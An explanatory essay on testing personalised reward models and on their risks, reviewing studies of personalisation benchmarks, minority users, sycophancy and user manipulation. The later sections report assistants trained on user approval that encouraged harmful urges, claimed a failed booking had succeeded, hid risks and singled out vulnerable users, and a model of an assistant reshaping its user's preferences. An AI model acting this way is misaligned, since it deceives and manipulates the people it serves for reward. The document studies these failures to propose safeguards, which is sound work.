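A personalised reward model can predict a user's held-out choices well without using any information about that user, because people agree about many outputs. Pairwise accuracy alone therefore can't show that personalisation works. A developer also needs to find out how much of the accuracy comes from information about the individual, and whether a more accurate reward model leads to outputs that person likes better.

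### The test in five steps

1. **Split by user as well as by pair.** Set some users aside before training, then give the model part of each one's history and have it predict the rest. For users who stay in the training data, hold out some of their pairs, and keep pairs that share a prompt or an image on the same side of the split. Where tastes may change, as in HorizonBench, the test pairs should be more recent than the history.
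2. **Train a shared reward model on the same data.** It should have the same base model, pairs and training settings, and lack only the information about the user. A ready-made reward model is a poor substitute because it differs in too many other ways.
3. **Swap the histories.** Give the model another user's history and test it again on the original user's choices. If accuracy stays the same, the history may only be showing the model what people generally choose. The label-reversal test is a useful companion, since it checks whether the model uses the record of which outputs the user chose.
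4. **Report results by user and by history length.** A good average can hide a group of users for whom the model does worse than chance.
5. **Check the outputs.** Have the personal reward and the shared one each choose from the same candidates, and let the user compare the two choices blind.

How far accuracy should fall after a swap depends on how often the two users agree. Suppose the model predicts a user correctly with probability q from that user's own history, and two users agree on a share a of pairs. With the wrong history, the model is right if it predicts the other user correctly and the two agree, or if it gets the other user wrong and they disagree:

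accuracy after the swap = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

If accuracy (q) starts at 80% and the two users agree on 75% of pairs (a), accuracy falls to 65%. If they agree on 94% of pairs, it falls only to 76%. A small fall may therefore mean only that the two users have similar tastes. The formula assumes that pairs the users disagree on are no harder to predict than others.

### What 100 pairs can show

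If a model predicts 70 of 100 choices correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, which is too wide to distinguish a useful personal reward model from a mediocre shared one.

This calculation treats the 100 choices as independent, but some users' choices tend to be easier to predict than others'. If each user contributes m pairs and results for the same user have correlation ρ, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten users, ten pairs each and ρ = 0.1, it rises from 4.6 to 6.3 percentage points. A developer can estimate the standard error by repeatedly resampling whole users, with all their pairs, and recalculating the accuracy.

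Testing both models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose only the personalised model is right on 15 of the 100 pairs, and only the shared model is right on 7. The personalised model's accuracy is then 8 percentage points higher, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

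Even a large test may reveal little about any one person. In the test by Bai and colleagues, PAT's average accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 0.6 points if ρ is 0.1, but for a single user with the same accuracy and 50 test pairs, the standard error is 6 points. The solution is to report results for groups chosen in advance. When Bai and colleagues split their results by history length, user-specific weights added 5.5 to 7.9 points in each of the four groups.

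### Why the same dataset gives baselines of 50% and 70%

PAT's shared baselines reached 65.9% and 69.5% on Pick-a-Pic. When Lee and colleagues tested PIGReward on the same dataset, four well-known shared models (CLIPScore, PickScore, HPS and ImageReward) scored between 49.6% and 51.0%. Both tests took their pictures from Pick-a-Pic but otherwise had little in common.

| | PIGReward's test | PAT's test |
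|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000, by Lee and colleagues' count | The 631 with the most pairs |
| History per user | 8 choices | From 11 to more than 60 pairs |
| Users' own data in training | Test data kept separate from training data | Other pairs from the same users |
| Test pairs | One score with ties and one without | 50 random pairs per user, each with a winner |
| Shared baseline | Ready-made models | One set of weights for everyone, fitted to the training pairs |
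| Best shared model | 59.9% | 69.5% |
| Personalised model | 63.8% | 77.1% |

Part of the difference arises because Bai and colleagues' shared baseline model was trained on other choices by the people in the test, often about the same captions and images. But this can't be the whole explanation, because PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic and did much better in the test of PreferThinker.

The treatment of ties probably matters too. HPS scored 50.1% with ties and 6.65% without them. The lower score probably arose because the test treated nearly equal scores as ties and counted them as errors. Otherwise, a developer could get about 93% accuracy by reversing the model's choices, which seems unlikely. Lee and colleagues don't define the two measures, so the scores alone can't confirm this explanation.

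The low baselines are also surprising because Lee and colleagues criticise Pick-a-Pic for mostly recording general preferences. If they are right, a shared model trained on it should do well.

The size of the claimed gain depends on the baseline. PIGReward beats PickScore by 12.8 points but UnifiedReward-Think by only 3.8. UnifiedReward-Think is a shared model that reasons before it judges, and it scored 59.9% in the same table without any information about the user. PAT's gain of 7.6 points over its stronger baseline is better evidence of personalisation because both models learned from the same pairs, but it applies only to users in the training data. Comparing PIGReward and PAT would require testing both on the same split, alongside a shared model trained on that split.

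### More disagreement, more to gain

Results also depend on how much the users in a dataset disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three text datasets. They first measured the disagreement in each dataset and how often a majority vote matched each user's choices.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% depart from the majority | Majority vote matches each user |
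|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The last column shows roughly how well a shared model could do, and a user's own consistency limits how well any model could do. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are at most about 90% consistent. If so, personalisation could add only 3 to 9 points on the Reddit summaries. It could add over 40 on P-SOUPS, whose simulated users are perfectly consistent and hold deliberately opposed preferences.

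On P-SOUPS, where simulated users have opposite tastes, the methods' results differed by as much as 36%, while on the Reddit summaries, which use real people's preferences, nearly all of them performed alike. A large gain on such simulated users is therefore a poor guide to the gain to expect from real ones.

The most accurate method on all three datasets trained one model for everyone, with a learned vector for each user. It used every pair twice, once with the user's own vector and once with a generic one, so it learned individual and common preferences together. Separate models for each user came second, at most 6% behind. Separate models have been found to need far more data, but these users had each supplied thousands of pairs. Prompting a 7-billion-parameter language model with three of the user's past choices gave results close to chance.

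Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users on PersonalLLM, using 30, 100 and 300 pairs. GPO, which processes past choices as lists of numbers, was nearly as accurate as a separate model trained on the user's full data. It had done poorly in Wang and colleagues' test with four pairs, so the length of the history may explain the difference. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the shared model.

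### Users hidden by the average

One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate model captured them. The jointly trained model had the best average but captured this user's preferences only partly.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in text by measuring accuracy separately for users with common and uncommon preferences. It used simulated PersonalLLM users and the DSP dataset, which it grouped by preferred style. P-RLHF in the table is the jointly trained method that ranked first in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

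| Method | PersonalLLM, all | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, all | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 83.2% | 56.7% | 87.9% | 71.7% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 81.3% | 50.3% | 86.7% | 70.2% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 80.6% | 34.0% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 86.5% | 70.3% | 89.3% | 77.1% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighted training | 87.6% | 73.3% | 90.1% | 75.8% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
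| PAFO | 88.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 78.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO averages 80.6% accuracy on PersonalLLM but is wrong about minority users two times in three. Judging from the averages, these users make up about 15% of the test, so even a complete failure on them has little effect on the average. VPL and GPO were designed to personalise, but both did worse than the Bradley-Terry model on these minority users. One likely reason is that the training loss sums errors over all pairs, and most pairs come from people with common tastes.

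PAFO tries to help the minority without harming the majority:

1. It trains a reward model on everyone's pairs, which mostly learns the majority's preferences.
2. It makes a copy for each minority group and trains the copy further on that group's pairs.
3. It trains a single final model, starting from one of these copies, to reproduce the score gap that the appropriate group's model gives each pair. With q for the probability that a gap implies, the loss is

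   α × Bradley-Terry loss + (1 − α) × cross-entropy(q from the group's model, q from the final model)

The developer needs group labels only for training. Afterwards, the final model relies on the user's past choices and a vector learned for that user's ID. New users have no such vector, so these results may not carry over to them.

Much of PAFO's lead over the Bradley-Terry model comes from having any information about the user. PAFO's minority accuracy is nearly 5 points higher than P-RLHF's on both datasets. Simply giving minority pairs more weight gets within 2 points of PAFO's minority accuracy, but on DSP it lowers majority accuracy by 2.4 points compared with the Bradley-Terry model. PAFO almost avoids that drop but doesn't improve on the Bradley-Terry model for DSP's majority, despite the paper's claim that it raises accuracy for both groups.

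### Pairs that differ only in fit to the user

Another way to keep general preferences from inflating accuracy is to build pairs in which both outputs are good. *Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 such pairs of text answers, one pair per user. Each user's question, past posts, and rubric of what they wanted from the answer come from LaMP-QA. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it.

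Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal rubric, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Both were of high general quality, but the chosen answers scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher for factual accuracy and 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness, depending on the subject. They also differed in style enough that a simple classifier, given only how often each answer used words such as "the" and "of", picked the chosen one up to 65% of the time.

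Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.9% on lifestyle questions. The models in this test received no information about the user, so the figure is better understood as the accuracy that a judge shared by all users can reach on these pairs. The paper instead presents it as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation. When Gemini received the user's true rubric, it scored 98% to 99%, so its errors without the rubric came from not knowing what the user wanted.

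Learning this from a user's past posts was much harder. Adding the raw posts lowered accuracy. Training a separate model to write a likely rubric from the posts and the question reversed this loss, and often raised accuracy above the level reached without user information.

Fine-tuning reward models to use a written summary of the user helped more often with a larger base model. The summary improved results in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with an 8-billion-parameter model, by as much as 7.4 points, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The best fine-tuned result in every subject, 69% to 71%, came from the 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model without the summary. The paper's appendix suggests, however, that this version still received some other context about the user.

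### From accuracy to outputs people prefer

*Personalized RewardBench* also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful it is. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model. Each reward model was then used to train that language model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A larger language model scored the resulting answers against the users' rubrics.

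The benchmark's ranking of the six models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. But a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four. The paper defends the result on the grounds that each model's accuracy is measured on about a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies precise, but the correlations are still calculated from only six models.

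In the individual results, benchmark accuracy is only loosely related to performance in the two uses. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both. PPO training with two of the six reward models produced answers that satisfied the rubrics less well than the starting model's answers, even though both reward models had benchmark accuracies above 60%. The training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so over-optimisation is a likely cause.

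The model that scored these answers had agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. Agreement is much lower when the answers were not written to satisfy or violate a rubric. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about real users from their chatbot conversations and had five language models write a generic and a personalised answer to the same prompt. Three annotators compared the two on a five-point scale and rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones.

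Model judges gave higher ratings than the annotators and often ranked the answers differently. Their rank correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.11 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.36. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3.

The annotators didn't agree closely with one another either, with a rank correlation of 0.325. If that is the average across pairs of annotators, standard formulas imply that a fourth annotator would correlate with the average of the three at about 0.44, and that a perfect predictor of the opinions they share would reach about 0.77. The best judges are therefore not far behind another person, but well short of what a model could achieve.

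These annotators were also judging on behalf of somebody else, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

They also found that several open-weight judges gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the annotators were nearly indifferent to this. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges. A personal reward model trained on those judges' choices could learn the same bias and favour answers that mention the user's interests even when those answers are no more useful.

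### Losses that the user's own choices don't reveal

Fine-tuning a reward model to predict a user's choices can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it for individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for text reward models. For the simulated users of P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, it predicted their choices better, but its safety and reasoning results fell by up to 20%. For the real annotators of Reddit summaries, neither its predictions nor its safety and reasoning results changed much.

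The P-SOUPS users' preferences concerned expertise, informativeness and style, and they hadn't asked for unsafe answers, so the model probably lost some of what it had learned earlier while it was learning these preferences. Fine-tuning the same model on pooled choices would show how much of the loss comes from personalisation and how much from any further training. Either way, a developer should run safety and reasoning tests on the personalised model, because the user's held-out pairs may contain no example of what it has lost.

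## Keeping a personal reward from rewarding flattery, manipulation or harm

A personal reward model can predict a user's choices well and still be a bad thing to maximise, because people don't always choose what is good for them. If a user picks the flattering answer over the accurate one six times out of ten, a model that predicts this correctly will score the flattering answer higher, and an assistant that always shows the highest-scoring answer will flatter this user every time.

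An assistant that learns over months can also raise its reward by changing the user into someone who is easier to please, rather than by finding answers the user likes better.

### An assistant that changes its user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed function. In their version, an action can also change the person, and therefore the function that scores every later action.

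Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, seeing one is worth −100 to him and turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each further one is then worth +100 to him, but if the assistant stops, he returns to his natural state. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step therefore gives a total reward of −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. If doing nothing is worth 0, an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he feels them at each moment will make him a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, although he would have objected at the start.

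Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose judgement should count. The table shows six of them applied to Bob, who starts in his natural state.

| What the assistant maximises | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's judgement at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob's judgement at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories, even with one step to plan | Ignores all his earlier objections |
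| Bob's judgement at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Bob's immediate reaction only | Leaves him alone | Can favour clickbait, whose costs come later |
| Bob's judgement at each moment, with a ban on influencing him | Leaves him alone | In most of their examples, allows only doing nothing |
| An outcome that every version of Bob prefers to doing nothing | Leaves him alone | May also allow only doing nothing |

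If the developer fits a reward model once and never updates it, it works like Bob's initial judgement. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose personalised reward model learns from a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the model brings it closer to Bob's current judgement. Giving older choices less weight over time is a sensible way to follow ordinary changes in taste, but it also erases the evidence that Bob once objected.

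Banning all influence would be too strict, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots precisely because they want to change.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small text model with safety training, and had language models play the users. After each round of conversations they trained the assistant on the ratings, then repeated the process. It learned to behave badly in four settings:

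- When users wanted approval for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

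These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a case where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer looking at average behaviour would have noticed almost nothing. A personal reward model could make this worse, because it would score harmful encouragement highly for the users who reward it.

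The experiment made vulnerable users easy to spot, since their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It shows that training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often this would happen with real people. Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the assistant's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a model judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

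A related problem affected real users the following spring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

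OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Three days later it began fully reverting to the previous version, and it promised to block future releases over such problems even when user ratings look good.

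This was a shared reward, and several changes came at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings alone contributed. But the episode does show a weakness in using blind comparisons to test a personal reward. If a reward model has learned to please users in ways that are bad for them, asking the same users which answer they prefer may not reveal it.

### How strongly people reward agreement

Agreeing with someone is a fault only when the situation calls for correction or doubt. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, across three datasets of human choices between text answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

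| Dataset | Who chose | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when it was appropriate. The most relevant exception for personal rewards is Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers to their own questions. These users clearly preferred agreement even when they were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. We can't tell from these averages whether everyone slightly prefers agreement or a few people want it nearly every time. If it is a few people, their personal rewards would favour agreement as strongly as they do.

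Written criteria can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO on each rubric, and separately on a rubric for the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The difference is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But a reward model that turns "this user likes supportive answers" into criteria could easily end up rewarding sycophancy in the same way.

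### What a profile does to an assistant's answers

The next experiments give text models information about a user and measure how the answers change. They don't train a personal reward, but they show what kind of answers one would have to choose from.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular synthetic user, and gave them to 14 models. They varied the context before each message.

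| What the model read first | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A profile of this user | +6.97 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long series of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| Long conversations with a user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of this user, then the maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
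| A profile of this user, then this user's conversations | +3.53 |

The matching profile had the largest effect, so the models were responding to who the user was. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. But long conversations increased agreement even when they came from somebody else, which suggests that personal conversation in general also makes models more agreeable.

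Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of personalisation depends on the task. They gave nine models randomly chosen synthetic personas, and a model judge compared the resulting answers with ordinary ones, where 50% means no difference. For personal advice, the personalised answers were warmer, offering more emotional validation in 65.8% of comparisons. They also challenged the user more, and were more accepting of how the user framed the problem in only 26.8% of comparisons. For moral judgements, they were again warmer, but their acceptance of the user's framing (50.9%) and their allocation of blame (50.3%) didn't change. In debates, where the model acted as the user's peer, personalised answers were more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons.

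Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role as adviser or peer. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in their questions and in what the judge measured. Openness in a debate isn't necessarily a fault, since the debate questions have no agreed answer.

Kelley and Riedl's debates also seem to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that somebody else's profile hardly matters, because the debates used random personas that still had a large effect. Different measures may explain this, since a model can sound more open to a view without endorsing a false claim. In longer debates, which Kelley and Riedl ran with one model, adding a persona didn't make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but rebuttals that drew on the persona's invented personal experience did.

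The same thing seems to happen with real people. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either read fixed statements on controversial topics or debate the topics with an ordinary or personalised chatbot. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots' positions moved towards theirs. Personalisation increased both shifts, and turns in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to trigger a change.

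Memory systems cause a wider problem called over-personalisation, in which an assistant uses personal information where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy, and repetition across different requests, using 1,700 questions about 20 users. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, and higher scores are better. The recall scores come from LoCoMo, a separate benchmark of long conversations.

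| Memory | Recall | Avoids irrelevant personal references | Resists false facts | OP-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 99.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 48.7 | 77.6 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.1 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| MEMOS | 77.9 | 42.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 |

MEMOS remembered far more than plain retrieval but also over-personalised more. Adding memory lowered every model's overall score, by 26% to 61%. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems fetch entries even when none is relevant, and that the models then give each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Filtering or compressing the memories afterwards helped only partly, and often made useful personalisation worse.

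*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of profiles and retrieved memories separately in 13 models. Without personal information, GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 out of 100 for resisting sycophancy. It scored 72.9 with memories, 10.3 with a profile and 20.5 with both. The drops with a profile are far larger than the 7 points in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, partly because the judge scored how far an answer moved from an ordinary one towards the user's preferences. This scoring counts some legitimate personalisation as sycophancy.

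Their test of advice is harder to dismiss. They listed the options that would be useful to a particular user and measured what share of them the model mentioned. When GPT-5.4 was given a profile, its share fell from 87.4% to 34.2%. A user can't choose an option the assistant never mentions, so the user's feedback can't correct this either.

### A floor under the personal score

A developer can limit what a personal reward may favour by requiring every answer to pass a shared test first:

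choose the answer y that maximises r_u(x, y), subject to a(x, y) ≥ τ

Here, a is a score for accuracy or safety that is the same for all users, and τ is the lowest value of a that the developer will accept. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they feel better, and the assistant has three candidate answers, with scores invented for this example.

| Answer | Personal score | Accuracy | Personal score + 2 × accuracy |
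|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, trust your own body" | 3.0 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| A warm, short answer advising the user to ask their doctor first | 2.0 | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| A long, dry answer giving the same advice | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.4 |

Ranking by the personal score alone puts the first answer on top. A weighted sum puts the second on top, but the order would reverse if this user liked reassurance slightly more and the first answer's personal score were 3.5. With a floor of 0.8, the second answer wins in both cases. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update illustrates the weakness of a sum, since new rewards diluted the one that had been restraining sycophancy.

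The accuracy floor has to apply to each answer. If a developer only requires average accuracy above 0.9, an assistant that scores 0.95 with 98% of users and 0.2 with the other 2% would average 0.935 and pass, despite failing the kind of users that Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to target.

A floor also depends on how accurate its shared score is. If that score wrongly passes 5% of false answers and the assistant generates ten of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming independent errors. The assistant will then choose that answer if it is flattering enough to get the highest personal score. Williams and colleagues' filter may have failed in a similar way, by removing obvious manipulation and leaving the subtle kind. The shared score should come from a separate model that has not been fine-tuned for individuals, because Dong and colleagues found that such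 fine-tuning can make a reward model worse at judging safety. Information about a user, such as an allergy, may raise the floor but should never lower it.

### Personalising style but not facts

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes letting assistants adapt freely in tone, length, format and technical level. Accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people would stay the same for everyone. Assistants could personalise their responses on value-laden and emotionally charged topics only with safeguards.

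Kelley and Riedl's advice results give some support to this division, because the models became warmer without becoming more accepting. But other evidence suggests that style and substance are hard to separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Kelley and Riedl also warn that users may mistake warm, hedged answers for agreement. Length can affect substance too, because a short answer may omit a side effect the user needed to know about.

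A developer can keep the user's profile from affecting the content of a response by having the assistant write it without seeing the profile, then use the profile to adjust only the wording. To test this, the developer can reverse a preference in the profile and check whether the claims change. When Wang and colleagues reversed preferences on questions that called for a neutral answer, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side.

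It is easier, but less reliable, to ask the model to consider whether the profile is relevant before it answers. Wang and colleagues found that this request largely stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from making irrelevant personal references, raising its score from 15.6 to 91.0. But it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting sycophancy from 14.9 to only 34.0, compared with 99.8 without any personal information.

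### Discounting choices and resetting profiles

If the assistant has changed what a user wants, the developer could give less weight to choices the user made after the change. Suppose a user picked the more cautious of two answers in 14 of 20 early comparisons but, after months of agreeable answers from the assistant, in only 8 of 40. With equal weights, cautious answers make up 37% of the user's choices. If each later choice counts a quarter as much as an early one, their weighted share is 53%.

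Nobody knows the right weight, because the user may have changed their mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues' nearest equivalent scores outcomes by the preferences the user would have developed without the assistant, so it would also ignore anything worthwhile the user had learned from the assistant. A developer can get better evidence by giving one group of users personalised answers and another group unpersonalised ones, then comparing how their preferences change. Jiang and colleagues' participants hardly changed their opinions in one session, but the study doesn't show what would happen over a year of daily use.

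Users can correct some mistakes themselves. Gârbacea recommends letting them view, correct, delete and override learned preferences, or reset the whole profile. These controls work well when the assistant has misread someone and the profile is in words, but resetting a written profile does nothing if the user weights remain. The controls also won't help Bob, who would read "likes conspiracy theories" and agree. Keeping dated versions of the profile would at least let him see that he once wanted the opposite.

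### What a user vector can reveal

Developers should treat a list of user weights as identifying data, even if it looks anonymous. Thirty-three independent yes-or-no preferences are enough to give everyone on Earth a different pattern, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Real weights overlap and shift as the user makes more choices, but they are also more detailed than yes or no. Gârbacea warns that preferences about style and content can reveal political views, health, finances and sexual orientation, even if the user never mentioned them.

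Image archives carry a further risk because they show other people, such as a friend in the background of a dinner photo, who never agreed to help an assistant learn the user's taste. If the developer extracts the preferences and then deletes the pictures, there is less to leak, but nobody can later check the inferences or repeat them with a better model. When a user deletes a photo, the developer should also delete its caption and refit the user's weights without that photo, which is quick in a factorised model. If the photo helped train the shared dimensions, removing its influence is much harder.

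Gârbacea suggests two technical protections. Federated learning trains a shared model on users' own devices, which send back updates instead of the data. Differential privacy adds noise so that the result would be almost the same without any one person's data. Both suit the shared dimensions. Differential privacy can't protect a user's own vector in the same way, because the vector is useful only if it depends on that user. But the vector is small enough to stay on the user's phone, which could use it to choose among answers from the developer's server.

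### How far to personalise

Gârbacea argues for personal rewards because pooled ones serve an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets an assistant that is wrong on all three. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that a few developers and researchers set the norms for hundreds of millions of people, but they put more emphasis on limits. *Personalisation within bounds*, the 2023 version of their paper, proposes a three-tier system in which users personalise within bounds set by organisations and by national or supranational authorities.

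Gârbacea also wants bounds, so the dispute is mainly about how confident to be and who should set them. One objection is that personal models could manipulate people. Gârbacea replies that pooled models also manipulate people, by making everyone more alike, and that the risks of personalisation are manageable.

The first part of this reply has some merit, because Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to target vulnerable users without a personal reward. Pooling users' feedback therefore doesn't protect them. But making people more alike is different from exploiting one person's weakness, and it is too early to call the risks "manageable" when filters, safety training and self-reflection have all worked only partly. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation helps minorities without harming anyone else, but this overlooks the loss of safety and accuracy that can come with it.

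The case for personal rewards is already strong enough to justify using them for tone, length and format. For politics, health worries and family quarrels, Kirk and colleagues' outside limits seem wiser, because a company that profits from satisfied users shouldn't be the only one to decide when its assistant agrees with them too much.
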